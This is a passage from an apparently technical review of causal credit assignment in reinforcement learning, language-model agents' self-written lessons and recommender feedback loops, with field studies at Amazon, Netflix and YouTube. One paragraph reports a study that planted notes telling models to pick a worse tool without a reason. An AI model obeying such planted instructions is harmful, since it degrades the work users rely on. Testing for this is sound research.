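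Another assumption is about whether chance events would have turned out the same if the agent had acted differently. Suppose an agent correctly calls heads on a coin toss. Most people would say that calling tails on the same toss would have lost. In Li and colleagues' procedure, a different call leads to a new toss, which tails would win half the time. The agent's records fit either assumption because they never show both calls on one toss. If the agent guesses at random and earns 1 for a correct call, the credit for calling heads is 0.5 if the toss stays the same and 0.25 if a different call leads to a new one.

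### Results on small problems

The full SkillLuck test had 100 steps, but only the first action mattered and, on the skill branch, the last action the agent chose. Li and colleagues trained agents with their method, two standard algorithms and eight earlier ways of assigning credit, with 50 runs per condition. Without added noise, several of the other methods did at least as well as theirs. When they added noise with a standard deviation of 3 to every reward, their method succeeded most often, and both standard algorithms failed.

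The results were clearer in a related task, where only the first of 100 actions affected the final reward and the noise had a standard deviation of 10. The method found the right action in every run, while REINFORCE found it in about 58% of runs and PPO, a widely used successor, in about 5%. The method needed about a quarter as many episodes as PPO, but each episode required an extra simulation, so it used about half as much simulation in total.

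A third task tested delayed rewards. The agent had to make the right choice at every step of a chain to earn the full reward, but it could stop at any step and take a smaller one. Every method received one successful episode to learn from. With chains of 15 steps or more, only the new method combined with a special way of replaying past episodes still worked, and even that combination did worse as the chains grew. The new method used 16 extra simulations per episode in this task and needed more simulation in total than the other methods.

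These problems are small enough that every state could be listed in a table. Li and colleagues leave Atari games and simulated robots to future work. Like the replay tests of world models, their method needs a simulator that can return to an earlier state. A learned world model could replace the simulator, but if it predicted the effects of actions wrongly, the credits would be wrong too.

### Choosing the baseline

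In the lottery, the counterfactual Shapley method gives a winning purchase 499.5 in credit when the baseline is the agent's own policy, because half the replacements also buy the ticket and win, making the average simulated return 499.5. The credit is 999 if the baseline never buys tickets and zero if it always does. The advantage of the purchase is −0.25.

The advantage measures whether buying the ticket was a good decision, given what the agent knew before the draw, so it is the number to use when deciding whether to buy another. The counterfactual credit measures how much the purchase contributed to this particular result. It helps explain where the money came from, because there would have been no prize without a ticket.

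Li and colleagues show the same dependence on the baseline in a small grid world, where an agent fetches a key, unlocks a door and walks to a goal in 13 steps. Compared with random behaviour, nearly every step gets similar credit, because one wrong move could prevent success. With a baseline that follows the shortest path to the goal but ignores walls, the steps after the door get almost no credit, since the baseline would have taken them anyway. The credit goes to picking up the key, opening the door and the earlier moves the baseline would not have made.

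Assigning credit within a team also requires a baseline. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) compares giving every agent the team's full reward with giving each agent the difference between the team's reward with and without it. Under the second method, an adviser gets no credit if the solver would have succeeded without its advice. But if either of two agents could have done the job alone, neither gets credit, whereas the Shapley value would give each of them half.

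### Policies that copy lucky runs

Some agents learn by imitating the actions that preceded high returns. A Decision Transformer, for instance, learns to predict actions from the situation and the return that followed, and its user then asks for a high return. In the lottery, every record with a return of 999 includes a purchase, so an agent asked for 999 would always buy a ticket and lose 0.5 on average. It has learned P(buy | win), which is 1, but it needed P(win | do(buy)), which is 1/2,000. More data would not correct this. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) tests the problem with a choice between a certain reward of 1 and two gambles. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that a Decision Transformer asked for high returns chose the risky gambles, even with unlimited data. In a version of Connect Four, an agent can win by careful play or by stacking four pieces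 in the rightmost column, which works only if a nearly perfect opponent fails to block. An agent that copied the quickest wins would learn to stack. According to the survey, imitating high returns finds the best policy only under strict conditions, including an almost deterministic environment. *Dichotomy of Control* (2022) proposes conditioning only on what the agent's actions can influence, and reports better results than ordinary return conditioning in highly random environments.

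### Lessons that language models write from their runs

Many agents built on language models keep written notes instead of adjusting numerical values. The model writes a lesson after a run and reads it before a later run, so a single unlucky result can become a general rule.

Suppose one tool has succeeded in 202 of its last 240 runs (84%) and another in 145 of 240 (60%). An agent that chose between them at random would succeed 72% of the time. If it chooses the better tool and the tool fails, its return of 0 is the sum of 0.72 in starting value, 0.12 in skill and −0.84 in luck. The decision was still good, and the failure lowers the tool's record only from 84.2% to 83.8%, so an agent that learned from it to switch tools would be responding to luck.

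*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested whether models write and follow such lessons. It used 256 invented settings, each with a routine task, such as exporting data or sending invoices, and two tools that cost the same. The better tool had succeeded in 80–93% of recorded runs and the worse one in 50–70%. One more result could not change which tool had the better record.

For each setting, Nakayashiki scripted a previous run in which an agent used one of the tools, and assigned it a success or a temporary failure. The model wrote a lesson from this run using instructions from ReasoningBank, a memory system with separate instructions for successes and failures. A fresh session of the same model then received the full record of both tools, the result of the previous run and one item from memory, and named the tool it would use first in the next run. Because Nakayashiki assigned the outcomes,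 the results do not depend on whether agents report their own successes truthfully.

Eleven models gave 90,084 answers, and all of them could see from the record which of two tools was worse. After the better tool failed by chance, the models chose the worse one in 11.6% of next runs when they had the lesson written from that failure. They did so in only 0.4% of next runs when they instead had either an irrelevant note or a lesson written from a success of the better tool.

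The lesson had this effect only when models also read that the previous run had failed. When the previous run had succeeded, models with the same failure lesson chose the worse tool 0.2% of the time. The study did not test a note that restated the failure without giving advice, so part of the effect could come from reading about the failure twice.

Some of the 11.6% may be reasonable. In half the settings, the record stated that failures were independent one-off events. There, compared with the irrelevant note, the lesson raised the rate of choosing the worse tool by 4.2 percentage points more after a failure than after a success. Where the record did not state this, the figure was 18.1 points. In those settings, a model might reasonably suspect that the tool was still faulty, although the lesson gave it no new evidence for that. The two halves used different settings, so the comparison does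 not prove that the statement made the effect smaller.

Lucky successes had almost no effect. After the worse tool succeeded by luck, models chose it again in 0.4% of runs with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant note. The corresponding interaction was 0.2 points, with a 95% interval from −0.1 to 0.5. Nakayashiki suggests that the instructions may explain the contrast with failures, because the instructions after a failure are to explain why the run failed and how to prevent it, which implies that something should change. After a lucky success, the record itself contains evidence against the worse tool. The scripted runs also differed in that the agent gave a reason for choosing the better tool but not for choosing the worse one.

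### Differences between models and two remedies

With the failure lesson, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool after the better one failed. Claude Haiku 5.5 did so in 5% of runs and GPT-6 Luna in 3%. The other six models did so more often. The table shows how often they chose the worse tool after a chance failure, with lessons from three versions of the writing instructions and with the irrelevant note.

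| Model | Standard instructions | One version for both outcomes | With a note on judging decisions | Irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 6.6% | 33.1% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 3.1% | 16.0% | 0.0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 18.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 0.4% | 10.5% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 6.3% | 2.0% | 0.0% |

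Each model read only lessons it had written, so a high rate could reflect poor lessons, poor use of them or both. In one example, Qwen 3.8 Max wrote that if a backup tool fails, the agent should immediately try the other one in the same run. In the next run it used the worse tool first, citing this advice. The lesson made sense for recovering from an error but did not apply to a new run. In a similar case, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote that one failure in about eight runs was normal and that the agent should keep using the more reliable tool.

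Nakayashiki also planted notes that told models to use the worse tool without giving a reason. Kimi K3 never followed these notes and Grok 4.7 followed them in only 4 of 1,024 answers, but both models often followed their own misleading lessons. A security test that used only planted instructions would have missed this problem in both models.

The first remedy added three sentences to the writing instructions, telling the model to judge the decision by what the agent knew beforehand and to recommend a change only if the decision was unsound by that standard. This lowered the average rate from 11.6% to 7.5%. The second remedy used the same instructions after both successes and failures, and invited the model to say so if nothing needed to change. It lowered the rate to 3.1%, though the study does not show which of these two changes mattered more. Neither remedy clearly helped Mistral Large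 4.

The models named a tool but did not run it, and each read a single lesson once. An agent that accumulates hundreds of lessons could do better or worse. The models could also see the full record of both tools, which an agent relying on its notes may not have. The study did not include failures that signaled a real change in a tool. If an update had broken the better tool, its first failure would be worth remembering, but a model told that one result proves little might not record it.

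## Simulations of recommenders retrained on behaviour they shaped

A recommender that retrains on its own log also learns from data shaped by its past choices, and what it learns affects every user at once. The service shows people some items, records what they click, watch or buy, and trains on that record before it recommends again. Most users never see most items. If a user has never clicked on a documentary, she may dislike documentaries or the service may never have shown her one, and the log looks the same either way. Some standard training methods assume that users prefer the items they clicked to those they did not, so they treat an item nobody has seen as if nobody wanted it.

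Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, describe two film viewers, one who likes drama and horror and one who likes drama and science fiction. By chance, a recommender first shows both of them a drama, and both rate it highly. It then recommends more dramas, collects more high ratings and infers that the two viewers have the same taste. The ratings are all honest, but the log contains no ratings of horror or science fiction, which would distinguish the two viewers.

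*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) calls the underlying problem *algorithmic confounding*. The confounder is the user's taste, which affects the current click directly and affects the recommendations through earlier clicks. A model that leaves out the recommendations will attribute some of their influence to taste.

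### A simulated community

Chaney and colleagues simulated 100 users, with ten new items arriving in each round. Each user has a fixed utility between 0 and 1 for every item and knows about 98% of it before choosing. In each round, the user takes the item with the highest value of

known utility × n^(−0.8),

where n is the item's position in the recommended list. To beat the item in first place, an item in tenth place must be more than 6.3 times as attractive to the user. Nobody takes the same item twice.

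Four of the six recommenders were simplified versions of real methods. They ranked items by popularity, by how well the items' attributes matched the user's profile (content filtering), by the choices of the user's social contacts (social filtering), or by *matrix factorisation*, which describes each user and item with a short list of numbers learned from past choices. The other two were included for comparison. One ranked items at random, and the "ideal" one ranked them by the user's true utility, which no real service could know.

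The researchers measured similarity with the Jaccard index, which is the number of items two users have both taken divided by the number that at least one of them has taken. If two users have each taken ten items, five of them in common, the index is 5/15, or one third. People with similar tastes should end up with similar items, so the researchers subtracted the same users' index under the ideal recommender.

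In one condition, each recommender trained once, after 50 rounds in which users saw only new items in random order, and then ran for another 50 rounds. Users soon became slightly more alike than under the ideal recommender, but the excess faded. In the other condition, each recommender trained after ten such rounds and retrained in each of the remaining 90. Every system except the random one then made users more alike than their tastes warranted, and the excess kept growing without a corresponding gain in utility. Users who got less utility relative to the ideal recommender also tended to be more like their nearest neighbour. This loss is measured against a recommender with perfect knowledge, so it does not show that users would have been better off with no recommender.

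### How much of the similarity comes from feedback

The two conditions differ in initial data as well as retraining. The recommenders that trained once had 50 rounds of data that no recommender had influenced, while the retrained ones started with only ten.

Krauth and colleagues better isolated the effect of feedback in a version of the same simulated community. They compared ordinary retrained matrix factorisation with a copy that made its own recommendations but learned only from ratings of randomly chosen items. Although the copy had no feedback loop, its recommendations were more alike across users than the ordinary system's. In a second simulation, with tastes fitted to real film ratings, the ordinary system's recommendations were more alike. Some of the similarity that Chaney and colleagues attributed to feedback may therefore come from the recommendation method or the amount of data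 it had. However, Krauth and colleagues measured the similarity of recommendations, not of choices.

Results also depend on the data and on which comparison researchers make. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, started from real Amazon purchases and Last.fm listening histories, then simulated two years of choices with eight recommenders that retrained every month. An adoption rate set how often users chose from the recommended list instead of choosing for themselves. After two years, users with higher adoption rates had generally spread their choices more evenly over the items they consumed, especially on Last.fm. On Amazon, however, total purchases became concentrated on fewer items. The Gini coefficient is 0 when all items sell equally and close to 1 when a few items account for nearly all sales. Under one recommender, it was 0.71 with no adoption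 and 0.95 with full adoption. On Last.fm, total listening changed much less.

Within each simulation, however, individual users' choices became less even over time, whatever the adoption rate. Barlacchi and colleagues attribute this decline to the feedback loop, but recommendations cannot explain all of it, because it also occurred at an adoption rate of zero, when nobody follows a recommendation. The model of how users choose without recommendations probably contributes, since 40% of the items a simulated user considers are ones that user has already chosen most often.

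Simulations like these can show that, if people choose as the model describes, retraining on their choices can be enough to make their behaviour more alike than their tastes warrant. They can't establish the size of the effect on a real service, because the simulated size depends on numbers that the researchers chose. Chaney and colleagues report that their results held under other assumptions about the effect of list position, which supports the direction of the effect but not its size. Their finding about utility depends more heavily on the user model. Their users already know nearly all of their own utility for each item, so recommendations give them little new information and influence them mainly by reordering the list. People who knew less about the items would have more to gain. The simulation also holds tastes fixed, so it can't produce the preference shifts that Carroll and colleagues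 studied.

*EchoTrace* (2026), which simulates recommenders built on language models, instead replaces a chosen share of users' recorded activity with recommended items. This assumes that users accept those recommendations.

### Popularity that depends on early chance

In *Emergent Instabilities in Algorithmic Feedback Loops*, Burghardt and Lerman (2021) asked whether the same item would become popular if history ran again. They simulated a recommender with 4,000 users and 200 items, starting with data on 0.1% of possible user-item pairs. At each step, the recommender offered every user one item they had not yet received. The user accepted it with a fixed probability that depended partly on how well the item suited them and partly on a bias, β, towards accepting items whatever their qualities. The recommender retrained after every step.

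A "greedy" recommender always offers the item it predicts the user is most likely to accept. Halfway through the simulation, an item's popularity under this strategy could differ widely between runs, and it did not reliably indicate how many users would accept the item if everyone were offered it. Both problems grew worse as β increased. Burghardt and Lerman explain this with an extreme case in which the model describes each item with a single number. The model then ranks the items identically for everyone, so all users are first offered whichever item happens to rank highest on the sparse early data.

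Occasionally offering a random item removed much of the instability. The system then predicted almost as accurately as one that made only random offers, and at any given time users had accepted more items than under the greedy or fully random strategies. When the bias varied at random between pairs of users and items, the gain in accepted items was very slight.

Every simulated user eventually receives every item, and the order does not affect acceptance, so an item's final popularity is the same under every strategy. The strategy affects only how soon the item becomes popular. On a real service, most items never reach most users, so an item with bad luck early on might never recover.

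### Offline tests that favour the old system

Researchers often compare recommenders offline by hiding part of a log and testing how well each system predicts the hidden part. Chaney and colleagues point out that this favours systems similar to the one that produced the log. For example, the widely used MovieLens ratings come from a site that recommends films by collaborative filtering, which relies on the behaviour of similar users. Other collaborative filtering systems will therefore probably score well on these ratings.

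Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis found in *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems* (2020) that a handful of items can determine the result of such a comparison. They tested two standard methods, BPR and WMF, on MovieLens, and used the number of ratings each film had received to estimate how often the original system had shown it. Higher scores in the table mean that films a user liked appeared nearer the top of the list.

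| Test data | Share of ratings | Films | BPR | WMF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All films | 100% | 3,449 | 0.373 | 0.369 |
| Less exposed films | 99% | 3,445 | 0.339 | 0.350 |
| Most exposed films | 1% | 4 | 0.695 | 0.418 |

WMF did better on 99% of the ratings, but four films reversed the overall result. In Simpson's paradox, a trend that appears within groups of data disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. The MovieLens case is a looser example, since WMF was ahead in only one of the two groups. If each group were weighted by its number of ratings, WMF would still score higher, at 0.351 to 0.343. The standard score instead gives the most credit for the top of each user's list, where widely shown films are likely to appear.

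MovieLens has no ratings of randomly chosen films to check which method is really better. A Yahoo! music dataset allows that check, because 5,400 users each rated ten randomly chosen songs. BPR beat another method by 0.270 to 0.266 on the ordinary ratings but lost by 0.169 to 0.172 on the random ones. Five of the 1,000 songs accounted for the reversal.

Jadidinejad and colleagues then ranked 104 versions of various models twice, once on ordinary ratings and once on ratings of randomly chosen items. They compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and averages 0 for unrelated ones. On the Yahoo! data, τ was 0.62 with the standard test. It was 0.71 when they scored heavily and lightly exposed songs separately and averaged the results, weighted by each group's share of the ratings. On a small dataset about shopping for coats, τ rose only from 0.20 to 0.28, so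 even the improved test's ranking matched the random-item ranking poorly.

### Weighting by the inverse of the probability

*Inverse propensity weighting* corrects a log by giving more weight to events that the system made unlikely. The *propensity* is the probability that the system took the recorded action. Let e(x) be the probability that the film service described earlier shows its film to a user in group x. Let A be 1 if a user saw the recommendation and 0 otherwise, and let Y be 1 if the user watched the film. Then

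E[A × Y / e(X)] = Σ_x P(x) × e(x) × P(watch | x, shown) / e(x) = Σ_x P(x) × P(watch | x, shown).

The service's own policy, e(x), cancels out. If taste is the only common cause of showing and watching, the final sum is P(watch | do(show)). Replacing A with 1 − A and e(X) with 1 − e(X) gives P(watch | do(not show)).

In the earlier case, the service shows the film to 90% of the 500 fans and 10% of the 500 other users.

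| Group | Users | Watched | Weight | Weighted number who watched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fans who saw the recommendation | 450 | 369 | 1/0.9 | 410 |
| Others who saw it | 50 | 11 | 1/0.1 | 110 |
| Fans who did not see it | 50 | 40 | 1/0.1 | 400 |
| Others who did not see it | 450 | 90 | 1/0.9 | 100 |

The raw contrast is again 50 points. The weighted rates are 520/1,000 (52%) and 500/1,000 (50%), which gives the true effect of 2 points.

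Suppose the service shows the film only to fans. The second row of the table is then empty, and weighting cannot replace the missing data. The weighted viewing rate for showing the film falls to 410/1,000, while the rate for not showing it is still 50%, so recommending the film would appear to reduce viewing by 9 points. Dividing by the total weight instead of the number of users gives 82% against 50%, which overstates the film's benefit from being recommended.

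Small probabilities cause a milder problem. In the table, each of the 50 non-fans who saw the recommendation counts as ten users. The number of them who watch would typically vary by about three between samples, which moves the estimate by 3 points, more than the effect itself. If only 1% of non-fans saw the recommendation, five people would represent 500, and the typical error from that group alone would be about 9 points. *A tutorial for propensity score weighting methods* (2025) discusses responding to extreme weights by estimating the effect for a different target population. For example, an analyst could focus on users who had a reasonable chance of either treatment. This reduces the noise, but the estimate then applies mainly to those users.

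A service can record its own propensities, but researchers with public data usually have to estimate them. Jadidinejad and colleagues estimated them from each item's popularity and assumed they were the same for every user. Weighting with those estimates did not bring the rankings significantly closer to the random ratings than the standard test did. They suggest that their separate scoring method worked better because it uses the estimates only to sort items into groups, so errors in them do less damage.

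### Adjusting for what the recommender had inferred

Taste itself never appears in a log. Krauth and colleagues' method, *causal adjustment for feedback loops*, relies on the fact that the service knows what its own recommendations depended on. In round s, they depend on the preferences that the system inferred in the previous round, Θ̂_{s−1}. True taste affects the recommendations only through that inference, so adjusting for it is enough:

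P(ratings | do(recommendations)) = ∫ P(ratings | recommendations, Θ̂_{s−1}) P(Θ̂_{s−1}) dΘ̂_{s−1}.

This is the backdoor adjustment that Rezende and colleagues applied to an agent's intended action. The system weights each rating by the inverse of the probability that it would have made that recommendation, given Θ̂_{s−1}. The service can calculate this probability exactly, without guessing at users' tastes.

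Ordinary weighting would fail on services that never recommend the same item twice to one user, because the probability of recommending it again is zero. Krauth and colleagues fill these gaps with data from other rounds, which requires three assumptions. Recommending an item to one user must not affect that user's ratings of other items or other users' ratings in the same round. A user's response to an item must not change over time. Each item must also have had some chance of being recommended to each user in at least one round, which would not be true of a service that always shows its top-scoring items. The method also assumes that nothing outside the system's inferences, such as a user's search for a film, influences both the recommendation and the rating.

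The main test simulated 3,000 users and 1,000 items. The mean squared error on randomly chosen items was 2.001 without correction, 1.896 with the best earlier correction and 1.818 with the new one, averaged over ten runs. But the simulated service explored far more than most real ones would. An item the user had not yet received was only ten times as likely to be recommended if it was in the top 100, so close to half of all recommendations came from outside the top 100. The test therefore shows that the correction helps when a service never repeats an item to a user but gives every unseen item a real chance of appearing.

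In their other simulations, where the system retrained on responses to its own recommendations, the correction also improved accuracy, though training on randomly chosen items usually worked better. The correction made recommendations less similar where feedback had made them more similar. In the version of Chaney and colleagues' community, however, both the correction and training on random data increased similarity.

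### Newer corrections

Some recent methods model exposure in more detail. *Debiasing Sequential Recommendation with Time-aware Inverse Propensity Scoring* (2026) estimates both whether and when a user was likely to see an item. To train that estimate, it adds invented exposures to the real ones, such as a similar or popular item at the same moment, so the accuracy of the weights depends on how realistic those additions are. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025) discusses a bias that arises even when all items appear equally often. An item that usually appears beside popular alternatives gets fewer clicks than one that appears beside weak ones. Choice models, which predict a click from all the options displayed, can reduce this bias.

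*Causal Representation Learning for Generalisable Recommendation* (2026) proposes a training criterion that changes what the model learns instead of reweighting its data. The paper proves that, with unlimited data, this criterion favours representations that keep the causal content of a recommendation and discard information that only reflects confounders.

Spotify already withholds some recommendations at random for its experiments. *Incremental Recommendation via Causal Models* (Vlontzos, O'Riordan and colleagues, 2026) uses them to train a model that predicts how likely a user is to stream an item with a recommendation and without one. Subtracting the two predictions would not give the recommendation's effect, because Spotify counts streams for minutes to hours after a recommendation but for two days after a withheld one. The system therefore recommends an item only if the user is likely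 to stream it with a recommendation and unlikely to stream it without one. In a live test on millions of users, this rule cut recommendations by 7.1%. Consumption of recommended content changed by −0.37%, with a 95% interval from −0.86% to +0.21%.

Vlontzos and colleagues are not justified in inferring that about 93% of the original recommendations reached people who would not otherwise have found the content. Spotify set the two thresholds to meet a target reduction in recommendations, and a stricter threshold would have removed more of them and implied a lower figure.

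Few corrections have been tested under repeated retraining. Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025), in *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, screened 347 papers and found only 24 that tested a correction in a multi-round simulation or a live experiment. Most of the 24 measured either performance or fairness, but not both. The review also cites simulations in which a correction worked at first but failed after many rounds.

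### The cost of random exposure

All these corrections work better when the service sometimes shows items it would not normally choose. *KuaiRand* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Chinese video app Kuaishou did this for two weeks in 2022. The app replaced one video in a user's recommendations with a random one, with a fixed probability that the company keeps secret, and did not tell the user. The resulting dataset has 1.19 million random exposures among 27,285 users, or about 43 each, compared with about 11,800 ordinary recommendations each over a month.

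A little randomness can therefore produce a large dataset, but the choice of video pool limits what researchers can learn from it. The random videos came from a set of 7,583, from which Kuaishou had removed advertisements and other spam, while the ordinary recommendations covered 32 million videos. The researchers also dropped users who saw fewer than ten random videos, so the dataset under-represents people who rarely use the app.

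Burghardt and Lerman's simulation probably understates the downside of random offers, because its users decline an unsuitable item and keep using the system, whereas real people may stop. Burghardt and Lerman warn that random items could be of low quality or harmful, and suggest drawing them from a screened set.

The benefits of exploration are also easy to miss. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) notes that ordinary experiments on exploration often find no change or a fall in engagement. If only some users see unfamiliar videos, the service still learns which ones are good and can recommend them to everyone, so the comparison group benefits too. Su and colleagues therefore divided the videos as well as the users between the two groups, and found that exploration brought many more new videos to a wide audience. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*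 (2026) argues that a temporary campaign to show neglected content has a lasting effect only if the recommender is retrained on users' responses and those responses are strong enough to change its policy.

*Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026) finds that pushing all users to explore equally can harm some more than others. Inverse propensity weighting does not require equal probabilities, so a service could show fewer random items to people who dislike them, provided it records the probabilities it used for each person. Its estimates for those people would be noisier.

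## Field measurements of what recommenders cause

The usual measure of a recommender's influence on a live service is the share of visits that begin with a click on a recommendation. Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015), in *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, cite estimates of this kind, in which recommenders account for 10–30% of a site's activity and revenue, and explain why they are too high. Suppose a shopper looking at winter gloves on Amazon clicks on a recommended hat. That visit is attributed to the recommender, but someone buying winter gloves might well have searched for a hat next anyway. Sharma and colleagues call this a *convenience click*, as opposed to a *causal click*, which takes the shopper to a page they would not otherwise have visited. Convenience clicks are likely to be common, because a list headed "Customers who bought this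 also bought" consists of products that the same people tend to want.

### Sudden surges of visitors on Amazon

Because only Amazon could hide recommendations from randomly chosen shoppers, Sharma and colleagues looked for days when unusually many people visited one product's page while interest in the recommended products stayed steady.

Suppose a glove page gets 100 visits a day, and 12 of those visitors click its recommendation for a hat. One day a magazine mentions the gloves, and 400 extra people visit the page. Direct visits to the hat, through search for example, don't change, so the extra visitors were presumably not looking for hats already, which lets the surge serve as an instrumental variable. Clicks from the gloves to the hat rise from 12 to 24. The 400 extra visits led to 12 extra clicks, so the recommendation causes 3 clicks per 100 visits. On a normal day it causes 3 of the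 12 clicks, and the other 9 shoppers would have found the hat anyway.

The data covered nine months of browsing in 2013 and 2014 by 2.1 million people who had agreed to share it through Microsoft's Bing Toolbar. Amazon's web addresses showed whether each visitor had followed a recommendation. Sharma and colleagues found 4,774 surges, affecting 4,126 products, in which a product's traffic rose to at least five times its usual level. They kept the 4,314 in which direct visits to the recommended products varied by no more than 30% of the size of the surge. Recommendations caused about 3 clicks per 100 visits, at most a quarter of the clicks they normally received, and the rest would probably have happened anyway.

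About 30% of all product visits in the data came through recommendations, so a quarter of that is roughly 8% of traffic. This is close to the result of a randomised experiment that Sharma and colleagues cite, in which a Latin American shopping site showed recommendations to some of 600,000 users and withheld them from the rest. The recommendations raised page views by 5–9%.

Treating 75% as a minimum assumes that surge visitors respond to links as ordinary visitors do. People who come for one particular book may browse less, which would make the recommender look weaker than it is. The limit on direct visits is also a compromise. With 400 extra visitors to the gloves, direct visits to the hat could vary by 120 and still count as level. A stricter limit lowers the estimated effect, but partly because it selects products whose recommendations interest few people. The study also covered only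 one kind of recommendation, which was the same for every visitor to a page, and measured visits rather than purchases.

### The split-door method

Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2016), in *Split-Door Criterion*, returned to the same data with a method that does not need surges. Let X be daily visits to the gloves, R the clicks from there to the hat, and D direct visits to the hat. The method looks for 15-day periods in which X and D vary independently. In those periods, it takes the ordinary click-through rate to be causal:

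P(R | do(X = x)) = P(R | X = x).

The method relies on two assumptions. The first, *connectedness*, is that any hidden demand affecting both glove visits and clicks on the hat also affects direct visits to the hat. Suppose some shoppers always want a hat with their gloves, and all of them use the link because it is there. Their demand never appears in D, so the method would wrongly count their clicks as causal. Sharma and colleagues think this is unlikely on Amazon, where people can easily reach a product in several ways.

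The second assumption is that X and D do not look independent just because two influences cancel. A thermostat is designed to produce such cancellation, but exact cancellation is less of a worry here because demand for gloves and demand for hats usually rise and fall together.

More than 7,000 of about 114,000 candidate periods passed the test. The causal click-through rate was 2.6%, compared with 9.6% from counting clicks. Depending on product type, 50–80% of the traffic credited to recommendations would have occurred without them. The agreement with the earlier result is reassuring about the choice of surges, but both studies used the same toolbar records and the same kind of recommendation. The newer sample matched Amazon's range of product categories more closely, although it still had too many visits to e-books.

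### Personalisation at Netflix

A more recent paper, *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026), estimated how much Netflix's recommender adds to viewing. Five of the six authors were Netflix employees with a financial stake in the company, and the sixth was a paid contractor.

In their model, a user either watches one of about 7,000 titles each day or watches nothing. Title j has a score V_j, which combines how well it suits the user's taste, inferred from past viewing, with a bonus if Netflix displays it prominently. The probability that the user chooses it is

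exp(V_j) / (1 + Σ_k exp(V_k)),

where the 1 represents watching nothing.

Zielnicki and colleagues fitted the model to 35 days of viewing by about two million US users in early 2025. Netflix mostly shows people titles they are likely to enjoy, so the model has to estimate the bonus from the remaining variation in what they saw, including the recommender's random exploration. The researchers assume that this variation is unrelated to taste once the model accounts for the information the recommender used. This exchangeability assumption would fail if the recommender used evidence of a user's interest that the model did not include.

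The researchers checked the model against a five-week randomised experiment with eight treatment arms of about a million users each. Each arm saw more titles from one category, such as films, in place of randomly chosen titles from outside it. The researchers then calculated *diversion ratios*, the shares of the displaced titles' lost viewing that went to each alternative. If those titles lost 100 viewings and 20 of the users watched nothing instead, the diversion ratio for watching nothing would be 0.2. The model's predicted ratios had a correlation of 0.86 with the measured ones. Fitting the model to some of the experimental data gave similar estimates of the bonus.

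The experiment did not test the study's main results directly. Those come from using the model to simulate other recommenders.

| Replacement for the current recommender | Change in engagement | Change in concentration of viewing |
|---|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% |
| The most popular titles for everyone | −12% | +42.5% |
| Matrix factorisation | −4% | +37.5% |

Engagement is the chance that a user watches anything on a given day. Concentration is the sum of every title's squared share of viewing, and it rises when a few titles attract most of the audience.

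These replacements would change the home page much more than the experiment did, because the experiment's changes were comparable to those in Netflix's routine tests. The matrix factorisation system was also a basic, untuned version of the approach Netflix used around 2015, so the 4% figure may exaggerate the progress since then. But the model leaves out the trust that users would probably lose in a worse recommender, which would make the true losses larger.

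Zielnicki and colleagues also asked why the people Netflix recommends a title to watch it more than the average user would without a recommendation. They attribute 51.3% of the gap to *selection*, because those people were already more likely to watch. *Exposure*, the effect of recommending the title to an average user, accounts for 6.8%. The remaining 41.9% is *targeting*, the extra effect of recommending it to the people Netflix chose. For the film service that recommends only to fans, the gap is 0.82 − 0.50, or 32 points, of which 30 are selection and 2 are exposure. Targeting contributes nothing because a recommendation affects fans no more than anyone else.

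The large share attributed to targeting at Netflix partly reflects the form of the model. A title's bonus is the same for every user, and a bonus that triples the odds raises a 1% chance of watching to about 3% but a 10% chance to 25%. The model therefore tends to predict a larger effect on people who already like the title. That may be correct, but the diversion ratios don't test it directly because they are averages over groups of users.

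### Automated viewers on YouTube

Researchers outside a company can experiment on its recommender by controlling the viewers. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) investigated whether recommendations lead people to more partisan videos. They took 125 viewing histories from a panel of US desktop users, deliberately including many from the small minority who watched a lot of far-right content.

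For each history, four automated accounts watched the same first 60 videos, so YouTube had the same evidence about their preferences. One account then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. Another always chose the top recommendation in the sidebar, and the other two chose at random from the sidebar or the home page. Allowing for repeats, the experiment produced 1,304 sequences of 120 videos.

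On average, the accounts that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those watched by the account that copied the real person. The difference was small for people who watched mainstream content and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right content. Recommendations did not push the accounts steadily towards more extreme videos as they watched more.

In a second experiment, accounts with a far-right history switched to mainstream videos. Far-right recommendations had almost disappeared from the sidebar after about 30 videos, but a few remained on the home page after 90. A longer far-right history slowed the change on the home page but not in the sidebar.

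These results are good evidence against the idea that simply following YouTube's recommendations leads to ever more extreme content, at least for the system in early 2023. They are weaker evidence about how much the recommender influences real people. The real viewers had been using YouTube's recommendations when they chose the videos in the copied histories, so those histories are not a baseline without recommendations. Hosseinmardi and colleagues call the gap between the accounts "preference", but earlier recommendations may have helped to form that preference. Automated accounts also have no opinions, so the experiment cannot measure whether videos change viewers' opinions. The experiment compressed months of viewing into two or three days. It also cannot test claims about the system before 2019, when YouTube changed its algorithm to reduce harmful content.

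### A sleep reminder that increased viewing

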